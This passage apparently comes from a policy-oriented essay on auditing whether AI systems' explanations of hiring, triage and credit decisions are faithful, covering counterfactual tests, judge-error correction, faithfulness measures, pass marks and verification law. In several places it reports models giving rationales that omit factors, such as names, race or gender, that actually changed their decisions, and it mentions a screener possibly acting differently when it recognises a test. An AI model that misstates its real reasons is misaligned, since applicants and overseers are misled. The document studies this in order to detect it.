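The claim determines what counts as a case. The auditor needs 59 changed decisions to support the claim that, when the name changes the decision, the rationale omits it less than 5% of the time. The 500 pairs in the example produced 58, which would be one too few even if every rationale had mentioned the name, and some of those changes were random. Reaching 299 changed decisions at the same rate would take about 2,600 pairs. Testing 59 randomly chosen applicants would be enough to support the claim that fewer than 5% of applicants have a rationale that omits the effect of their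 name, provided the auditor ran each of them often enough to see the effect.

Detecting a net advantage for one group takes more data. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap between acceptance rates that McNemar's test can detect four times out of five if 20% of decisions change. That gap is 6.3 percentage points with 400 pairs and 3.1 with 1,600. An auditor who tests 50 factors needs a stricter threshold to correct for the number of tests, and 1,600 pairs can then reveal only gaps of about 4.6 points or more.

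All these figures assume a random sample of independent cases. Fifty-nine applications for payroll jobs support no conclusion about engineers.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An auditor with thousands of rationales will probably use a language model to judge whether each one mentions the factor. The model will make mistakes, so the auditor estimates its sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a sample of rationales labelled by hand. Sensitivity is the share of rationales mentioning the factor that the model identifies, and specificity is the share of rationales not mentioning it that the model classifies correctly.

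Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90, the specificity is 0.95, and the judge reports that 20% of rationales mention the applicant's name. That 20% includes some false alarms and leaves out some real mentions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

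true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6%

Out of 1,000 rationales, about 176 would mention the name, and the judge would correctly flag 159 of them. It would also wrongly flag 41 of the other 824, for a total of 200, or 20%.

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it and adds a confidence interval, which matters because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. In the example, the corrected rate would be 13.6% if the true specificity were 0.91 and 21.3% if it were 0.99. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) computes an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. It estimates a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, then recalculates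 the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the judge's accuracy. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

The correction formula cannot make up for an inaccurate judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the formula's denominator is only 0.20, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers a judge that flags failures with a sensitivity of about 0.2. If a judge that weak flags nothing, the result places no useful limit on the number of failures. An auditor who uses a judge to flag unfaithful rationales should therefore be wary of a result with no flags until the judge has also flagged some known failures.

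The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate for every factor. Arcuschin and colleagues found that judges tended to see a mention of education or work experience where the model had only restated the CV, but often missed cases where the model had openly favoured an academic field. The auditor should therefore calibrate the judge separately for each important factor. The correction applies only to the overall rate, so a person should read any rationale that the auditor intends to label individually.

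### Removing the cited reasons, or keeping only them

A counterfactual test of names wouldn't show whether the reasons in the rationale made any difference. *ERASER* (2019), a set of tasks for evaluating explanations that highlight parts of a text, defines two measures that do examine the cited parts. In these formulas, m is the probability the model gives to its original decision:

comprehensiveness = m(full case) − m(case without the cited parts)

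sufficiency = m(full case) − m(cited parts alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the real reasons for a decision should lower the model's confidence in it. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because confidence should fall only slightly when the model is given those reasons alone.

Suppose the triage tool gives a patient level 2 with a probability of 0.80, and the explanation cites a fast heart rate and chest pain.

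| | Probability without the cited findings | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the cited findings | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool used the cited findings | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Tool mostly used the patient's age | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Both measures require the model's probabilities. If a system returns only a decision, the auditor can estimate the probability by running the same case many times. If a screener answers "reject" in 24 of 30 runs, its probability of rejecting that case is about 0.8. For an explanation that ranks every word, ERASER removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averages the effect. It also scores a random ranking for comparison.

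Another option is to remove one word at a time and see how the prediction changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, did this using only a model's prediction interface. A 600-word CV takes 601 queries, one for the full text and one for each word removed. They recommend the method for checks before a system goes live, since it may take too many queries to run on every case. They also tested whether the most important word stayed the same after edits such as typos and missing words. It changed in 47% of cases for two older models but in 12.5% for four large language models. If the most important word changes this easily, two applicants with almost the same CV may get different reasons.

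Removal tests can mislead because a CV with holes in it is unlike anything the screener normally receives. The model may become less sure because the text is damaged, even if the missing words played no part in the original decision. A developer could also exploit the difference between whole and damaged texts to raise its scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), the researchers added a component that recognises which kind of input the model has received. On one task, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66 while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2. An auditor should therefore be cautious about a vendor's scores on these measures, and shouldn't treat them as evidence of fairness either. When El Kacemi and colleagues trained a legal model using a method meant to reduce bias, the sufficiency of its explanations got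 worse, but the disparities between groups did not shrink.

The tests need some adaptation for written rationales. For comprehensiveness, the auditor adds the missing leadership experience to Daniel's CV, as before. For sufficiency, the auditor can build a new input from the stated reasons, as *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* did. For Daniel, this would be a short CV with a strong payroll background, the certificate, no leadership experience and no name. If the screener offers an interview, the stated reasons weren't enough to produce the rejection. A rejection could mean either that the reasons were enough or that the CV was too thin.

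### Predicting new decisions from the rationale

A faithful rationale should help readers predict what the screener will do with a similar CV. Simulatability measures this improvement. A predictor, either a person or another language model, sees one CV, the screener's decision on it, and a second CV, and predicts the decision on the second. The predictor then makes the prediction again after also seeing the rationale. Hong and Roth ran both phases with people and with language models.

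Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the rationale and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the rationale eliminated a net 30% of their mistakes. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the rationales misled people. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had gains between 0.11 and 0.37.

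The result depends on how the second CV differs from the first. If the screener rejected Daniel because of his name, a predictor who reads that he lacks team leadership will wrongly expect it to reject Danielle too. But if the second CV differs only in years of payroll experience, the same rationale might score well. Mayne and colleagues chose real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which keeps the comparisons realistic and includes some combinations of changes.

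Some explanations can also be very bad even when the average is good. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictor models got the answer wrong when given it, and this happened in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In their income and breast cancer tasks, the features most associated with these failures were mostly ordinary ones such as education and occupation, so an auditor who tested only protected characteristics would have missed many of the failures.

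A language model acting as predictor may ignore the rationale. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave predictor models only a description of a task and the possible answers, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, the predictors got more than 70% of another model's answers right, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of those answers were wrong. Adding explanations improved the predictions only slightly. A predictor that knows how recruiters think could likewise guess most of a screener's decisions, so high accuracy with the rationale means little unless it is compared with accuracy without the rationale.

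Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the model made mistakes, because general knowledge helps less with those. An auditor could include CVs on which the screener's decision surprised experienced recruiters. The auditor should also use more than one predictor, since one of the four models the researchers tested showed the opposite pattern from the others. The predictor should not see anything that reveals the answer. When the researchers hid the names of the answers behind labels such as "Class_1", an "explanation" that only gave the hidden name beat every real one.

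### Access, and what a model's internals add

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | Repeated runs on edited cases, with decisions and rationales | The rationale omits something that changed the decision | Factors nobody tested |
| Comprehensiveness | Edited cases, with probabilities or many runs | Removing the cited parts made little difference | Whether anything else mattered |
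| Sufficiency | The same | The cited parts alone don't produce the decision | Whether the system used them in the full case |
| Simulatability | Decisions and rationales for many similar cases, which can be past ones | The rationale doesn't help predict decisions | Which factor is missing, and rare omissions |

None of these tests requires the model's source code or internal numbers. Testing simulatability also doesn't require new runs of the model if the employer has kept enough records, so it may suit an auditor when the vendor has refused access.

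An auditor with full access to the model could also read its internal activity, but the tools for doing so have limits. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three such tools, including the autoencoders that turn internal numbers into text, and asked it whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better than when given only the conversation. The autoencoders' descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find odd behaviours deliberately trained into a model, so the result may not apply to every use.

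*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. This means deriving predictions from the explanation and comparing them with what the model does after an intervention. If a tool reports that the screener represented Danielle as female, the auditor still has to find out whether that representation affected the decision.

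Changing the screener's internal activity, as Karvonen and Marks did to neutralise race and gender, gives stronger evidence than reading it. It can help show that a gap was caused by race or gender and not by something else associated with the names. Internal tools may also help where no clean edit to the input exists, for example if an auditor suspects that the screener behaves differently when it recognises a CV as a test.

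### How the test goes wrong

Edits often change more than the auditor intended. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model swap the schools on CVs for more or less prestigious ones, and in one pair it also turned a bachelor's degree into a two-year associate degree. When it added early jobs to make applicants look older, it also gave them more experience. The researchers' check for such changes ruled out 167 of 257 proposed factors in hiring, compared with 39 of 191 in loans, where it is easier to change one number alone. Some odd combinations still passed the check, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

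To catch bad edits, the auditor can show people some of the pairs and ask them to list every difference, without explaining why. A rationale that mentions an inconsistency in the CV also suggests a bad edit. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one factor at a time doesn't test how factors combine, and they found that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent patients. Using pairs of real applicants who nearly match avoids impossible combinations, but those applicants may differ in ways the file doesn't record.

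Tests can't catch a factor that nobody thought to test, but it can still show up indirectly. The rationales may pass for every listed factor while predictors who have read them keep misjudging what the screener will do. Or two applicants who match on every listed factor may get opposite decisions in repeated runs. The auditor can then work backwards from the surprising decision. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a language model that looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests 5 to 15 edits, at a cost of about $1 to $2 per investigation.

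Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a rationale has omitted a factor. "Not the right fit for the team" might refer to Daniel's sex, his experience or nothing in particular. A rationale can also cite a stand-in for the real factor, such as a hobby more common among men. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect such stand-ins. When two people label the same rationales, their disagreements can reveal the unclear cases. The language models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested as judges made mistakes on 4% to 10% of the rationales that people found clear, but on 24% to 48% of those that people found ambiguous. The auditor can report two omission rates, one that counts vague mentions as mentions and one that doesn't.

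A vendor may also update the model halfway through the test. Suppose the auditor runs all the male versions on Monday and all the female ones on Friday, and the vendor changes the model on Wednesday. The update could then cause many of the 58 changed decisions, yet the random rate estimated from reruns done on Monday alone would still be only 4%. Running both versions in random order spreads the effect of an update across them but doesn't remove it. To detect an update, the auditor can run the same few dozen unedited CVs every day of the test. If the decisions or the wording of the rationales for these CVs suddenly shift, the auditor should ask the vendor what changed and start the test again on a single version of the model.

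## Choosing a test and a pass mark when tests disagree

A tool's explanations may pass one of these tests and fail another, even when both are run correctly. Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and decide what failure rate to tolerate.

### Three measures, three winners

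The proof uses a model with four inputs. Suppose the model is the triage tool and the inputs are four findings about a patient: a fast heart rate, old age, chest pain and fever. When all four are present, the tool gives urgency level 2 a probability of 1.00. The findings are invented, but the numbers come from the proof, rescaled to probabilities. Three explanations each score every finding and cite the two with the highest scores.

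| Findings cited | Error in the numbers (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate and age | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Age and chest pain | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain and fever | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The error column shows explanation infidelity. To calculate it, the auditor removes one finding at a time, notes how far the probability falls, and averages the squared differences between those falls and the explanation's numbers. The first explanation's numbers match every fall exactly, but it does worst on the other two measures.

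The ranking of the second and third explanations depends on whether the auditor keeps only the cited findings or removes them. Age and chest pain alone give a probability of 0.35, slightly more than the 0.30 from chest pain and fever, so the second explanation scores higher on sufficiency. Removing chest pain and fever leaves a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.25 after removing age and chest pain, so the third scores higher on comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that adding a finding never lowers the probability.

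A proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored language models' written explanations with two faithfulness measures. The measures differed enough to affect which explanations the researchers selected as the most faithful.

Even a single test can give different results depending on how the auditor judges mentions of a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) re-examined the 10,276 answers from his experiments with planted hints. In a typical disputed case, a model writes that a professor suggested answer B, works through the problem, and says it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, tended not to. For hints of this kind,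 the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% under the combined keyword and panel procedure and 53.9% under Claude. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the combined procedure and seventh under Claude.

Young thinks both readings are defensible and recommends using at least two judging methods and reporting the range. Judging the whole set with Claude cost less than $50, so a second judge is affordable.

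The choice of cases can matter as much as the measure. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, every model's explanations improved predictions overall, but Gemma 3 12B's explanations made them worse on the moral dilemmas, with a normalised gain of −0.30. An auditor who tested that model only on moral dilemmas would have reached the opposite verdict from one who used all the cases.

### The faithfulness specification

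Shanklin and colleagues break a measure down into three choices: which comparisons to run, what counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results. Together, these choices form a faithfulness specification. Here are two specifications for Daniel's screener.

| Choice | Specification A | Specification B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | Change the first name on each CV | Add the qualification that the rationale calls missing |
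| Agreement | If the decision changes, a rationale cites the name | The rejection becomes an interview |
| Combination | Share of changed decisions | Share of all rejected applicants tested |

Daniel's rationale fails both tests. A different screener might reject Daniel for lacking leadership experience, but interview him if he had that experience or if his name were Danielle. Its rationale could pass B, because the stated reason mattered, but fail A, because his name mattered too.

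In symbols, let x be the case, e the explanation, and s(x) the model's score for the decision that e explains, such as its probability. A specification Σ has three parts, ν, ℓ and A, and the faithfulness of e is:

Faith_Σ(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

Each comparison ω produces an altered case x′. The rule ν determines which comparisons the auditor runs, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and A combines those scores, usually by averaging them.

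For comprehensiveness, ℓ is s(x) − s(x′), which is 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the explanation that cites chest pain and fever. Sufficiency fits the same form, with its sign reversed so that a higher value always means a more faithful explanation. For infidelity, ν covers many small changes to the case, and ℓ is minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual fall in the score.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form, covering feature attributions and sets of cited inputs, and suggest that a similar analysis may extend to other kinds of explanation. Under one of their conditions, the rule for choosing comparisons can't depend on how the model responds to the altered cases, so an auditor couldn't drop a name from the test for producing an awkward result.

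To choose between specifications, an auditor has to consider what people will use the explanation for, because better measurement alone won't show which is right. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of reasons is ambiguous. "Fast heart rate and chest pain" could mean that the patient's level would have been different without these findings, or that they were enough to produce it, and either can be true without the other.

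### Which two reasons to give for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit notices. The procedure compares a rejected applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors.

In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 on its own, and inquiries from recent credit applications add 2.5, for a total of 9.5.

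The procedure changes the reference applicant into the rejected one, one factor at a time, in every possible order. In half of these orders, credit history changes before utilisation and adds nothing, and in the rest it changes after utilisation and adds the full 4. Its average contribution is therefore 2, as is utilisation's.

| Factor | Share of the difference | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
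| --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4, which is more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would.

If the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the applicant's higher score, splitting the joint effect makes sense. The shares add up to 9.5, whereas the figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they include the joint effect twice.

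Splitting works badly if the purpose is to help applicants improve their record or find errors. For example, if the lender has the wrong utilisation figure, correcting it would remove 4 points, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

Notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their real grounds. Splitting is risky for this purpose too, because if one of the two joint factors were a protected characteristic, it could change the score by 4 and still not appear in the notice.

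Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. Here, credit history and utilisation would rank highest, but correcting both removes only 4 points, while correcting delinquency and inquiries removes 5.5. Shanklin and colleagues describe another case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither factor any weight.

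Regulation B requires a lender to give the true principal reasons for its decision but doesn't specify how to treat joint effects, so the lender has to choose a method and justify it.

The setting does narrow the choice of reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. Both are reasons to choose a reference close to the approval threshold, and one of the methods in the official commentary also supports that choice. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but they used a much more favourable profile in their example.

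### When analysts look inside the model

Examining a model's internals may not avoid these choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts would reach compatible accounts of the same model.

Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, on the simple task of finishing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with the right name. Analysts explain such behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that appears to produce it. This requires several technical decisions, including how to disable parts of the network and how to measure the effect. For seven such decisions, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a provider might file under the EU's AI Act.

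Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the rest no circuit met the threshold. Two of these combinations picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the 7,561, placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections.

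Standardising how the effect was measured, which was the most influential decision, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Removing circuit size from the statements and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced this to 27.1%. At equal sizes, the circuits gave more stable statements than randomly chosen parts of the network, so they weren't arbitrary.

These rates come from one old model and one task, so they may be very different for the model inside a CV screener. But the problem is more general. Mahale reports that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that a given behaviour does not have a unique explanation of this kind.

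Repeating an analysis with the same settings would not have exposed the problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes stability across random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, in its checklist for judging circuits. In Mahale's study, the seed determined which prompts the analysis used, and keeping it the same made almost no difference. A buyer given an account of a model's internals should therefore also ask whether a different method would support it.

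### Fix the specification before seeing results

Several explanations of one decision can all be true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose loan application fails. She would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but also if she had been a man. Both explanations pass a counterfactual test, but only the second reveals discrimination.

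A rule for ranking valid explanations settles which one the lender should give. If the lender has committed to the explanation with the fewest changes, it has to give the applicant the one that cites her sex. Without such a commitment, it can give either. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely distinguish deliberate selection from ordinary variation, even with full access to the stated procedure. Auditors can rerun a procedure to confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but this doesn't show whether the provider disclosed every alternative it tried.

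The practical rule is to fix the specification and the pass mark before anyone sees results. This protects honest auditors too. Suppose an auditor has five defensible measures, each with a 10% chance of passing a tool that ought to fail. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Real measures overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but an auditor who tries all five and reports the most favourable result will still pass too many bad tools.

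*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their methods, thresholds and decision rules before a run, along with any deviations they will allow. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting thresholds after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias. Mahale published his plan in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible result. His threshold rule discarded more than half the combinations, and he reported this instead of changing the rule.

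An auditor can still learn from a trial run, as long as the trial uses different CVs from the real test. If the chosen measure turns out to be flawed, the auditor should report the planned result, explain the flaw, and label any further analysis as an addition.

### Setting a pass mark

Setting a pass mark means choosing a tolerable failure rate, and no experiment can show what that rate should be. The AI Act similarly requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing measures and thresholds involves value judgments about which errors matter, and that technical standards are unlikely to settle these. It cites a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general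 population.

A pass mark based on the share of all applicants can hide failures. Suppose applicants' names change 1% of a screener's decisions, and its rationales never mention the name. The screener would pass a test that allows unfaithful rationales for up to 5% of all applicants, even though its rationales omit the name in every case where it changed the decision. The specification should therefore limit unfaithful rationales both as a share of all applicants and as a share of changed decisions.

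Averaging across factors can also hide a failure on one of them. If rationales omit nine factors 1% of the time and sex 40% of the time, the average omission rate is 4.9%, which passes a 5% limit. Protected characteristics need their own limits so that good results on other factors can't offset a failure on one of them.

There is also a case for making those limits stricter for sex than for CV layout. Omitting the effect of either from a rationale misleads the applicant, but omitting the effect of sex may also hide unlawful discrimination. An employer could tolerate a 5% omission rate for layout and investigate every confirmed omission of sex. It can't require proof that the omission rate for sex is zero, because no sample could prove that.

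Triage needs different limits. Age may be a good medical reason for a higher urgency level, so its influence isn't suspicious in itself, but a nurse still needs to know about it. The direction of an error also matters, because a patient rated less urgent than they are may wait too long. In this invented comparison, each tool has assessed 1,000 patients, half at levels 1 to 3 and half at levels 4 and 5.

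| | Omissions at levels 1 to 3 | Omissions at levels 4 and 5 | Total | Total if those at levels 4 and 5 count ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| Tool B | 10 | 25 | 35 | 260 |

Tool B has fewer omissions, but a hospital that gives this much weight to dangerous delays should prefer tool A. The factor of ten is a judgment about harm, and clinicians are better placed than the vendor to make it.

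Strict limits will also sometimes reject a tool whose explanations are good enough. A hospital can then keep the tool's urgency levels and hide its explanations, although nurses would lose any useful information in them. An employer that has to give applicants reasons can't do this, and may have to go back to recruiters, whose own reasons may be no more faithful. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that checks on explanations should tighten as the stakes rise, which fits a stricter limit for triage than for arranging interviews.

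### Is it too early for a legal standard?

The argument for waiting to legislate is that the research is unsettled. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 research papers on explaining AI from 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) also finds no agreed standards for comparing explanations. A law passed now might entrench a poor measure, and vendors would then design their tools to score well on it.

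The opposing view is that explanations don't all need the same measure. A regulator concerned with rejected job applicants only has to decide what applicants should be able to do with their explanations. If Daniel is to use the stated reason in an appeal, the test should check whether adding the missing leadership experience changes the result, and whether any unstated factor also changes it. The credit example partly supports this view, because the purpose of the notice narrowed the choice of reference applicant but didn't settle how to treat joint effects.

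Disagreement between measures also matters less when failures are extreme. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet never acknowledged race or gender. A more lenient judge might have found a few mentions, but hardly enough for a pass. Measures are more likely to disagree on whether a tool passes when it is close to the pass mark.

Lenders already have to give accurate reasons, and companies covered by the GDPR have to explain the procedure they actually applied. Waiting to set a specification therefore leaves each of them to decide privately what accuracy means, possibly after seeing which definition suits it.

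On balance, the evidence supports setting standards for particular uses, such as rejecting job applicants or refusing loans, if regulators revise them as measures improve. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) suggests a workable order, in which lawyers and engineers first agree on minimum thresholds and engineers then choose methods that meet them. The evidence doesn't yet support accepting a single analyst's account of a model's internals as proof of faithfulness. Mahale's criterion requires at least 80% of defensible analyses to agree on a statement, even at his most lenient tolerance, but the most common statement in his study reached about half that level.

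## What a verification requirement would have to specify

A verification requirement is a rule that makes someone test explanations for faithfulness and keep evidence that others can check. None of the main laws on automated decisions in the EU, the US or the UK expressly contains one. A legislature that wanted one would have to decide which explanations it covers, who tests them and with what access, which records companies keep, when they repeat the test, what they publish, and what they owe people when an explanation fails the test.

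### Starting points in standards and guidance

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that a system should give reasons, that its users should understand them, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and that the system should work only within the conditions it was designed for. The third principle, "explanation accuracy", is the property a verification requirement would protect. The report points out that the first two principles "do not require that an explanation correctly reflects a system's process". It also separates explanation accuracy from the accuracy of decisions, since a screener could pick good candidates and still give the wrong reasons for picking them.

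The principles are voluntary and set no passing score. Phillips and colleagues list ways to measure explanation accuracy, such as changing the inputs an explanation cites and measuring how much the output changes, but in 2021 they considered these measures unfinished. They also want any measure to allow for simplification, because a short reason given to an applicant will leave out details an engineer would want. A legislature could adopt their definition of explanation accuracy, but it would still need a test.

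International standards are less helpful on this point. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) allows an explanation to express either a "rationale", which is information on which the system based its decision, or a "justification", which is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. A paragraph of reasons written by a language model may therefore be only a justification. For example, Daniel's lack of leadership might be enough to reject him, although it had no effect on the screener.

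ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for the person affected may favour comprehension over faithfulness to how the system works, for instance by concentrating on things the person can control. That can be good advice for an engineer designing a screen, but if a law only told companies to follow the specification, an employer could defend Daniel's letter as a justification that is easy to understand. To prevent that, the law would have to require reasons that affected the decision.

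A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act, provided the EU has published the standard's reference for this purpose. The first standard written to support the Act, which covers quality management, came out in 2026, according to the European standards bodies (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The standards more closely related to explanations are unfinished. DIN's draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on helping staff interpret a system's output and on testing whether they rely on it too much, but no heading for testing whether the reasons the system gives are true. Such a test would fit naturally in a planned companion standard on transparency, whose scope appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

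### Which explanations the rule covers

Whether the rule applies should depend on how the decision affects the person. It would then cover the reasons given for refusing someone a job, a loan, a benefit or treatment whenever software made or recommended the decision. If it covered only fully automated decisions, an employer could avoid it by having a recruiter approve every rejection, which would not make the reasons given for the screening software's decisions any more accurate.

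The requirement should also cover reasons that only staff see, because a nurse acts on a triage tool's explanation even if the patient never reads it. The tester should examine the text as issued, after any shortening, and include letters in which a recruiter has copied the software's reasons. Existing rules can continue to cover general descriptions of a system in a privacy notice.

The test also has to cover every step from the submitted file to the final result. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides screening into five stages. Software extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts it into numbers, scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and then a person decides. Suppose the model gives Daniel 71 out of 100, and its explanation attributes the lost points to his lack of leadership. Separate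 software shortlists the top twenty and breaks ties by date of application, and Daniel loses twentieth place to someone with the same score who applied a day earlier. The explanation might be faithful to how he was scored, but it omits the tie-break that led to his rejection.

Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that verification addresses the wrong problem, and that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be a copy of the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that complicated models are generally more accurate on data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about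 as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 factors. The rules themselves are the explanation, and anyone can use them to recompute the result.

This argument is convincing for credit scores and for triage tools that use a few vital signs. A legislature could encourage such models by exempting them from the full test and requiring only proof that the published rule is the one in use. An auditor can check this by recomputing some results. The argument is less convincing for CVs. A simple rule might give points for having led a team, but applying it still requires deciding whether "coordinated month-end with two colleagues" counts. If a language model decides that, the same difficulty arises at an earlier stage. If a recruiter does, the employer saves much less time than it hoped.

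In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues object that people don't have to meet such a standard. Nobody tests whether a recruiter's stated reasons were the real ones. Phillips and colleagues review research in which people invented reasons for choices they had never made or misreported which facial features they had used to recognise someone. Having to put reasons into words can also make some judgments worse. A strict rule for software alone might lead employers to return to human recruiters whose reasons are no more faithful and much harder to check.

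Zerilli and colleagues are right that software shouldn't have to reveal its workings in more depth than a judge would. A counterfactual test stays within that limit because it only compares a system's explanations with its behaviour. Testing software also makes practical sense because, unlike a recruiter, it can assess the same CV afresh, and one screening program can give thousands of people the same false reason. But nobody knows how often recruiters' reasons omit what mattered, so a regulator has no basis for a pass mark that assumes people always give their real reasons.

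### Who runs the test

| Tester | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Knows the system and can spread the cost over many customers | Wants the product to pass, and may not know each customer's settings |
| Deployer | Has the real cases, prompts and settings | May lack the skill or the contractual right to test |
| Independent auditor | Has less at stake in the result | Depends on the client for access and perhaps for future work |
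| Regulator | Can compel access and publish what it finds | Can test only a few systems |

A sensible arrangement would be for the provider to pay an independent auditor to test each main version, the deployer to run a smaller test with its own prompt and cases, and the regulator to repeat some of these tests. Employers that deploy the system can't rely on the provider's test alone, because their prompts can change the result.

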